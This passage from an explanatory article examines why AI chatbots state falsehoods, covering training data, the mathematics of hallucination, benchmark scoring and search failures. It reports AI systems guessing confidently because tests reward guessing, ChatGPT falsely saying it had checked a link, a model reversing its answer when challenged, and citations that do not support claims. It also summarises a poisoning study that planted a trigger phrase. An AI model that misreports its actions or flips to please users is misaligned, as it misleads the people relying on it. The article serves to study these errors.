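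The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. But across all 24 topics, its scores were hardly related to the number of works. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model getting nearly everything right. For the best models, a shortage of text may now lead to errors mainly on very obscure subjects.

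### A few hundred planted documents

Bad data can also cause nonsense output. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

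This clearly proves that a tiny amount of text can cause a specific failure. It is a poor guide to everyday errors, because the planted documents were all designed to teach one response to one phrase, and the models behaved normally without that phrase. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. The study did not test ChatGPT or Gemini, though The Independent told its readers that both could be "poisoned" with a tiny sample of corrupted documents. The research on myths and random errors found that models often give the right answer despite plenty of wrong text. That is evidence against the idea, which a reader could easily take from the article, that a few bad web pages make a chatbot's answers worse in general.

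### Errors that good text does not prevent

Models can combine true pieces of text into false statements. When Smith and colleagues asked a very small Llama model for references in political science, eight of the nine it produced were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, each with a different publication year. The author and title are real, and the model could have produced the wrong years even if they appeared on no page in its training data. Larger models made subtler mistakes of the same kind, such as citing a real paper with the wrong journal.

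In an even clearer case, Ravichander and colleagues asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and some models described the meetings anyway. The researchers took 100 of these answers from each of three models that had given at least that many, then searched the training text, or their best guess at it, for documents that mention both people. They rarely found any. Most of these falsehoods were apparently not in the text, so fact-checking it would not have prevented them.

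Models also make errors about facts that the text states correctly. The same researchers looked at wrong answers about which universities US senators attended, and for the Llama models the correct university was often in the web text they searched. Models can also make errors when the right text is in the prompt. Among 100 errors in summaries by the better models, 83 came from mishandling the article being summarised.

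A fact may be in the training text without being stored in the model's weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse (for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, rather than where Oasis played its first gig).

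GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without intermediate reasoning, they failed the test on between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning cut the failures to 11–12%. The test is strict, since one wrong answer out of four counts as a failure, but it shows that these models often contain facts they don't produce.

The result also changes how to interpret the work on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. Of the facts it had stored, it knew 84.6% of those from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. So in the strongest models, rarity mostly makes facts harder to retrieve, and "it was never in the data" is the wrong explanation for most of these errors. Wikipedia is a favourable test, though, because developers are likely to include it in training, while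 a private person's birthday may well be missing altogether.

### What more or cleaner data would fix

Cleaning the text should help most with false statements, provided someone can recognise them. Adding more of the same web text won't help with popular myths, because the added text contains the same myths. Lin and colleagues thought post-training was a more promising remedy than larger models.

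Developers can't correct unbalanced training data by removing false sentences or collecting more text from the same web, because neither changes the proportions. They would have to decide what the right mix is and change the data to match it. Training on new text corrects outdated facts only until they change again. Retrieval is more practical for this problem because it can supply current facts without retraining.

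Kandpal and colleagues estimated that, where a model has too little text to learn from, even five times as much would usually bring only small gains. They compared five large collections of training text and found that all of them covered roughly the same facts well and the same facts badly. Adding web pages tends to add text about subjects that are already well covered, such as Dante. Aggressive cleaning could make coverage worse if it removes the only page about an obscure subject. Larger models help, but Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion weights, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. Both teams recommend retrieval for rare facts.

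None of these measures deals directly with the imaginary meetings or the facts that a model has stored but fails to produce.

### "The entire internet"

Some people also believe that a model passes on its training data, but conclude that they can rely on it. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and asked whether they check AI results. One respondent wrote, "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". Another said they never checked because AI tools give answers "from existing data available on the web". The respondent who complained about Reddit did check, using Google and looking for reputable sources.

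These people all assume that an answer is as good as its source, but they disagree about how reliable the internet is. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people reasoned each way. But when they asked respondents to highlight words they liked in sample explanations of AI, "huge amounts of training data" was among the popular phrases.

The trusting respondents have a point about common facts, because models are most accurate on the facts that appear most often online. But these respondents are wrong to expect the same reliability for everything on the internet. A model may get a little-known person's birthday wrong even when a page about that person is online and in the training text.

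## The view that errors come from predicting likely text

The popular version of the statistical account is that a chatbot "just guesses the next word". Experts often give the same explanation. Sharpton and colleagues tell life scientists that a model "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts", so a fluent, confident answer can still be wrong.

This is correct but incomplete, because a model also produces its right answers by predicting likely text. To be useful, the account has to predict which questions will get false answers, and how often. Adam Kalai and several co-authors have studied this mathematically.

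### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of the good reviews. People often post such things, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But a program that writes sentences like this unprompted will nearly always write false ones, because it has no information about who ate what. The same model can both predict text and generate it, and pretraining rewards only the prediction.

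Kalai and Vempala call facts of this kind, such as birthdays, arbitrary because nobody can work them out from other facts the way they can work out a sum. Their proof assumes ideal training text, in which every statement is true and each document contains at most one arbitrary fact. Even then, a model that predicts the text well will state falsehoods at a rate they can calculate.

Kalai and Vempala count a model as predicting well if it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day also meets it.

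A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. If 1,000 training documents each give somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are the only document to give that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

This rate estimates how much is missing from the text. If you read the 1,000 documents in random order, the last one has a 20% chance of containing a birthday you haven't already seen, because that happens only when the birthday is a singleton. The next document from the same source should therefore also contain a new birthday about 20% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

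A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays that weren't in its training data. If it reserved none, birthdays to which it gave zero probability would turn up a fifth of the time. But nothing in the training data shows which of these missing birthdays are true. Each person has 365 possible dates and only one is right, so 364/365 of that 20%, or about 19.9%, goes to wrong dates. Roughly one in five birthdays that the model writes will be false, even though every birthday in its training data was true.

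In symbols, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the singleton rate, C is the model's miscalibration (zero for a calibrated model), F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, H is the number of possible false statements of that kind, and n is the number of training documents. In words, the model states falsehoods at least about as often as the singleton rate, less a deduction for poor calibration and two deductions that shrink when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training text is large. The bound holds for at least 99% of possible training texts, whatever the training method. It also assumes that no unread statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

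The birthday example shows the reasoning, but it is too small for the bound itself. With 1,000 documents, 7/√n is 22%, which is more than the singleton rate, and with 364 wrong dates for each right one, 300F/H is 82%. The bound suits statements about lunches better, because false combinations of person, food, place and day far outnumber true ones.

The singleton rate is also easy to misread because it is a share of mentions, not of people. If the text gives 200 people's birthdays once each and another 800 people's birthdays ten times each, it contains 8,200 mentions and the singleton rate is only 2.4%. The bound also applies to what the model writes unprompted, when it mentions people about as often as its training text does. A user who asks mainly about obscure people will see many more errors.

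Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not cover invented references, probably the best-known chatbot error. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as its author's website, the publisher's pages and several indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to lead to invented references, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the real ones. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that a model's size has a large effect on the accuracy of its references. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for false statements in a summary, since a system could check each one against the source. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a model invents references because it writes likely text, though that explanation may well be right.

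### Writing a true statement is harder than recognising one

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They compared writing statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Any language model can be turned into a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues set a threshold of one divided by the number of possible errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a higher probability than that. They then imagine testing this judge on a mixture that is half true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half random errors. They prove that

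error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes statements above the threshold with how often they occur in real text.

The birthday example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the judge accepts every birthday the model has read and rejects all others. It then wrongly rejects the 20% of true statements that are new to it. True statements make up only half the test, so its overall error rate is 10%. When the same model writes, the full 20% of its probability goes to dates it can't know, which is twice the judge's error rate.

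Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model wrote above-threshold statements too rarely or too often, scaling their probabilities up or down would reduce its average penalty, so training pushes the model to make that change. The argument applies to any model trained to match the distribution of a body of text, including one that produced whole sentences at once. Kalai and colleagues note that people also speak one word at a time.

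The errors come mainly from imitating the text, not from doing it word by word, so the popular version is slightly wrong about the cause. Writing word by word may still add errors in practice. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model with limited computation may start a sentence it can't finish truthfully.

For arbitrary facts, the 2025 paper has a bound that also works for birthdays:

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

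where S is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model would then get at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models do no worse than roughly the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments largely confirmed the link between singletons, calibration and false statements.

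The comparison with judging also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after each, and likewise for "his mind". At least half of its completions across the two prompts will therefore be wrong, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting mistakes in the same group, and report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoids them by spelling the word out first.

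### Models that may say "I don't know"

These theorems put a minimum on the errors of pretrained models. A finished chatbot can avoid an error by abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's summary of the work that hallucinations are not inevitable. They describe a system that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never states a falsehood, but by their theorem it must be badly calibrated, because the frequencies of its statements don't match those in human writing.

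Post-training can make a model less calibrated. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. Vempala said in a talk about Kalai and colleagues' work that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text isn't enough to prevent errors, because the proof already allows for text that contains it. A good predictor learns to write "I don't know" where people write it. People might write it about a neighbour's birthday or the capital of Mongolia, but neither is evidence of what the model itself doesn't know.

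Some researchers still hold that some hallucination is unavoidable. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), fundamental limits and flawed data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate", and badly designed tests raise it further. The two positions are closer than they sound. The calculator with its list avoids errors by refusing almost every question, so it does not prove that a chatbot able to discuss anything could do the same. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, showing that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or lose part of the range of valid output.

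### Tests that reward guessing

Finished chatbots still guess, which is puzzling if post-training can teach a model to abstain. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a request for more context.

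Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy however poor the odds.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. They would also state the penalty in the question, so that the model can take it into account. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

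p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Here are some expected scores for answering, where abstaining always scores zero:

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
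| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering is the better choice in every row. At a penalty of 3, a model with 60% confidence should output "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They also give an example of how accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

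They tried a simple way of reducing errors on the same questions. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the share of questions each model got right and wrong, and the models abstained on the rest. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
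|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But all four became less accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score. It did so even when wrong answers carried no penalty, because the researchers then told the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

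This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful technique, but weaker evidence that they are the reason chatbots still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would mean training the same model under both scoring rules and counting the errors. Their claim that developers effectively optimise for test scores throughout their work is plausible, but they don't show which methods developers rejected for this reason.

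Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough either. Telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18, while Gemini's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Training for tests that reward guessing may have made them overconfident. They may also be bad at estimating whether their answers are correct, in which case new scoring rules will help only if training improves those estimates too.

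Abbott rejects the scoring explanation, answering OpenAI's summary with "I don't buy it" in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* accepts that tests reward guessing but also describes other incentives. If the ratings used in post-training favour long and confident answers, the model learns to invent detail. The problem gets worse when another language model does the rating.

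### How often current models guess

Some of the scoring has already changed. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding from its main index in version 4.0. One of the replacements was AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

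The latest version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026. Its score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, with 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong. On the earlier *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the previous version of the model scored 43, with 67% right.

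| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by half between the two versions, even though the test got harder. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. The share of questions that Claude left unanswered or only partly answered stayed about the same. The newer model makes fewer errors because it knows more, but it still guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer.

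Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have 4% in the last column of the table, which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate". Their overall scores were below 64, the lowest of Claude's best three, so they can have answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, Claude gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while these Gemini models give no more than about 65 right and 4 wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

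Small models can also be cautious. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the next lowest hallucination rate, 8%, and another small model had 1% on the earlier leaderboard. A program that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, so the hallucination rate is of little use without the accuracy. Artificial Analysis also chose these questions to be hard, so people who ask a chatbot about everyday subjects will see a smaller share of errors.

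### Confident errors about familiar facts

Abstaining when unsure doesn't prevent errors that a model makes confidently. The test of similar scientists by Hu and colleagues, published in July 2026 with the car wash questions, suggests that many errors are of this kind. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled out one of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little intermediate reasoning, correctly answered both separate questions about the relevant facts for 76% of the pairs of scientists. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. In each of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, both separate answers were wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations produced no errors.

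The singleton argument does not cover these errors, since the model had the facts. Hu and colleagues explain that a strong association outweighs the deciding fact. This is also a statistical account, but their data rule out its simplest form, in which models just tend to pick the more famous name. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas that tendency would have produced more.

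More reasoning cut the error rate from 24% to 6% for Claude and from 37% to 11% for DeepSeek. It barely helped GPT, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with the others.

Signs of uncertainty were almost useless for spotting these errors. Three methods that look for hesitation or for disagreement between repeated answers scored between 0.53 and 0.58 on answers from a small Llama model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. Larger models may give clearer warning signs. If they don't, the double-answer check would miss most errors of this kind, and so would any scoring rule that relies on making models abstain when unsure.

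Hu and colleagues don't claim to explain hallucination in general. They leave out invented answers that come from missing knowledge, which Kalai and colleagues' theorems describe. The two accounts therefore apply to different errors, and the tests don't show which kind people encounter more often.

### What randomness adds

People who know that chatbots choose words at random sometimes conclude that the randomness causes the errors. But in the earlier example, which used invented probabilities for Kalai's birth month, always taking the most likely token still gives a wrong month. One can work out how much error the randomness adds.

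Suppose a model is calibrated in the everyday sense, so that answers to which it gives a 40% probability are right 40% of the time. If it always gives its most likely answer, which has probability p, its error rate is 1 − p. If it instead draws an answer at random according to its probabilities, its chance of being right is the sum of the squares of those probabilities. That sum is at least p², so the error rate is at most 1 − p², or (1 − p)(1 + p). This is at most twice the error rate of always giving the most likely answer.

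Random drawing can therefore at most double such a model's error rate, and it comes close to doubling it only when the model is nearly certain and the error rate is already tiny. With the invented probabilities of 40%, 35%, 24.5% and 0.5%, the top answer is wrong 60% of the time and a randomly drawn answer 66%. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the two methods are wrong equally often.

Real chatbots are not perfectly calibrated, so these figures are only a guide. But Lin notes that chat products commonly use a low temperature by default and still make factual errors. Randomness matters more for nonsense output, where a single very unlikely token can spoil a sentence.

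Randomness can help people notice errors. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays in three attempts, which is a good reason not to trust any of them. The double-answer check also depends on this variation, because it would find no errors if the two answers were always identical.

### "Just autocomplete"

People who give the statistical account often also conclude that a system that only predicts the next word can't do anything impressive or trustworthy. Lin argues that "just autocomplete" correctly describes pretraining, but that people who use the phrase this way confuse the training objective with the finished product. In a product, other software can treat the model's output as commands, run them and return the results as new input.

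One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which gives OpenAI's Codex model access to a set of genetics databases. The model still predicts one token after another, but GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Another system, PaperQA2, also predicts text this way, but it finds and reads whole scientific papers before answering. Its answers to questions about the scientific literature were right 85% of the time, compared with 74% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

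AlphaEvolve, a mathematical problem-solving system built by Google DeepMind, is an even clearer example. It uses a language model to propose solutions, scores them automatically, and develops the best ones further. On 67 problems in areas such as geometry and number theory, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on several. Those improvements can't have been in the training text, because nobody had found them before. So we can't work out the limits of a system's abilities just from knowing that it predicts likely text.

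Lin also criticises the Association for Psychological Science for warning authors that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks the association treats the models as mere producers of text and overlooks systems that search and check. The criticism seems too harsh, because the warning is only about what the models can do, and it is true of every chatbot tested on AA-Omniscience.

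Guessing does little harm in AlphaEvolve because automatic scoring discards the bad proposals and keeps the rare improvement, so most proposals can be wrong. Lin therefore expects this method to work best where software can check the results, and less well where people disagree about what counts as a good answer. When a chatbot gives a stranger's birthday from memory, nothing checks its first guess before the user sees it.

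## The view that the prompt or the search is at fault

Many people look for the cause of an error outside the trained model. Some blame the prompt and think a better one would have got a better answer. Others think the chatbot searched for the answer and found the wrong thing.

### The case for blaming the prompt

A model's weights don't change between questions, so when a reworded question gets a better answer, the new wording is the obvious explanation. Adding information to the prompt can also help, as the scientists' profiles did in Hu and colleagues' test.

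*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives an everyday example of missing context. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied throughout the UK. A user can avoid this by naming the nation, though a careful answer would have mentioned the differences anyway.

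The form of a question also affects accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test, held between 9 and 22 February 2026, that used questions from BBC News with five possible answers each. When the researchers removed the options for a day, accuracy was 16–17% lower, although the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same. Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the difference. A chatbot that knows 80% of the answers and picks at random for the rest would score 84%, so guessing would add only four percentage points.

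A question can also contain a falsehood. When Ravichander and colleagues asked models about meetings that could not have happened, some accepted the false premise. Current chatbots are better at resisting well-known falsehoods. In summer 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot caught the false premise, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Fact-checkers had presumably already refuted many of these stories online, but they are much less likely to have done so for a false premise about a private person or a small company.

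Chatbots also seem to answer vague questions badly, though the subject of a question may matter more than its wording. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed chatbots' answers to 30 news questions. Leaving aside problems with sources, they found significant faults in 38% of the answers to "Is climate change getting better?" and 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But they found such faults in 47% of the answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", which isn't vague. The news about the earthquake had changed quickly, and chatbots often combine articles from different dates.

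### Clear questions with wrong answers

The request for Kalai's birthday was clear and specific, but all three answers were wrong. Another wording might have produced "I don't know", but it couldn't have supplied a date that the model didn't have. The question "Who is the Pope?" is also clear, yet in late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster the name of Pope Francis, who had died in April.

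Users can easily overestimate how much rewording a question helps. Suppose a chatbot gets a question right 40% of the time, however it is worded. Someone who tries three different wordings has a 78% chance of at least one right answer (1 − 0.6³), and will naturally think that the successful wording made the difference. To find out whether it did, the user would also have to repeat the original wording several times. Full Fact repeated its questions and got clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases.

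Blaming the prompt also makes the user responsible for the error, sometimes unfairly. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they hadn't been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Challenging the premise was the right response to the monastery question, but here the premise was true. A user who believed this answer would have wrongly blamed the question.

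### What users do about a wrong answer

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied how people respond when they notice a chatbot's error. In WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024, Erdal found 24 conversations in which the user returned to an error over several messages, and analysed six of them closely. Some users told the chatbot it was wrong, and some tested it with questions they could already answer. Others complained, or suggested a cause for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it.

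One user asked ChatGPT for a link to the driver page for an Acer laptop. After getting wrong links, the user asked for the page on Acer's Japanese website, a sensible fix for anyone who thinks the request was too vague. The next link was also wrong, and when the user complained, ChatGPT's answer included the sentence "It seems like the link may have changed since I last checked". As Erdal points out, it had never checked anything. A user with no other information could easily conclude that a search had failed, because the chatbot's apology implied it.

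Erdal argues that such apologies follow the user's lead and can't really explain an error, because the model has no memory of why it produced the earlier answer. The thesis describes an experiment in which Pütz and Esposito asked a model whether 9791 is prime. The model answered no. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and correctly answered yes. When they asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and went back to no. The follow-up questions contained no information about the number, yet a user who stopped after the first one would have thought that challenging the chatbot had fixed the error.

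People adapted to unreliable machines before language models existed. In a study by Stommel and colleagues, which Erdal also reviews, elderly people answered a health survey read out by a robot called Pepper. Misunderstandings occurred in all 36 interviews, mostly because the robot misheard people or did not respond. Participants repeated an answer more loudly or clearly 239 times and reworded it 51 times. One participant settled for "nine" after the robot misheard "ten" as "naught". People may reword prompts out of the same habit, whatever they believe caused the error.

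The 24 conversations can't show how often rewording works. Erdal searched for users' complaints and repeated apologies by the chatbot, so the sample excludes people who solved the problem at the first attempt and people who gave up without complaining. The conversations were also with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

### When a failed search is a real explanation

Pope and Tedre counted the belief that errors come from a failed search as a misconception. This is reasonable because they asked about language models, and a language model on its own does not search for anything. Lin cites other research in which users confused generating text with searching for it.

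But many chatbots now fetch web pages before they answer, and for them "the search failed" describes a real step that may or may not have gone wrong. Search also means that a chatbot can now use whatever pages it finds to answer questions about recent news that it would once have declined. According to NewsGuard figures cited by the EBU and BBC, chatbots gave no answer to 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 but answered all of them in August 2025, after adopting live web search. NewsGuard also found more false information over the same period and thinks this change was one of the causes.

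The study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC is one of the largest tests of such answers. In May and June 2025, broadcasters from 18 countries put the same questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four chatbots. According to the German broadcaster DW (2025), journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problems involved sources (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

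| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure falls from 45% to about 34%. The four chatbots were much closer on accuracy, with significant problems in 18–22% of answers. A true answer with a useless link could count towards the 45%, so that figure is not a rate of false answers. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they are campaigning for AI companies to credit their work properly.

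Part of Gemini's poor result may come from the prompt. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini attributed information to a source incorrectly or uncheckably, often by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suspect that these answers met the request in words only, but did not test this by asking the questions without the request. The other three chatbots received the same request and none had this fault in more than 4% of answers, so the prompt alone does not explain it.

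### Wrong pages, misread pages and empty citations

A search can return the wrong page. When the BBC asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited an article from 2006. Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with jokes from a satirical radio programme, the same kind of error as Google's advice to put glue on pizza.

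Sometimes the best page is hard for a chatbot to retrieve. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* suggests that companies that respect the BBC's restrictions on its articles may have more trouble retrieving them than less protected sources. In the same test, questions in Hindi tended to lead to English-language pages, though the researchers sent the questions from an American internet address, which may have exaggerated the effect.

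A search that finds nothing can also lead to an error. When Perplexity found no report on a Georgian broadcaster's website that Musk had given a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. In other cases, chatbots told users that a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject when it had.

Chatbots also make errors when they have found the right page. Gemini answered that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not doing enough against fentanyl trafficking. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. Perplexity quoted a trade union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions", where the BBC article it cited has "savage pay cuts". A model can make this mistake because it produces likely text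 instead of copying from the page, and a paraphrase may be about as likely as the original words.

In other answers, the citation doesn't support the claim. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, many of which appeared in neither of its sources. Several chatbots linked to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own websites. Yle's journalists called references that only look like evidence "ceremonial citations". When a claim isn't on the cited page, it may have come from the model's weights, and correcting the search results would not necessarily remove it.

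One of the answers about the Pope is especially hard to blame on the search. Copilot named Francis as the current pope, then gave the date of his death with a link to Wikipedia, so the search had apparently found the news. The model probably repeated the answer most common in its training text, since Francis had been pope for twelve years. The EBU and BBC do not count how many errors came from bad pages and how many from mishandling good ones, so we can't tell from their results how often the search was at fault.

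The results are also dated. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in mid-2025. This suggests that chatbots were improving, even though the first study used paid versions of three of the four chatbots. Yet in July 2026 the EBU still based its warnings about AI and news on the 2025 results, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots did better than search engines in that summer's test of propaganda questions, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Two products that both combine a language model with a search can therefore differ in how well they handle falsehoods.

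### Where users think the answer comes from

Users will blame an outside service only if they know one is involved, and they seem to learn this mainly from the screen. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US chatbot users. The participants went through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service. They then drew diagrams of where the information went.

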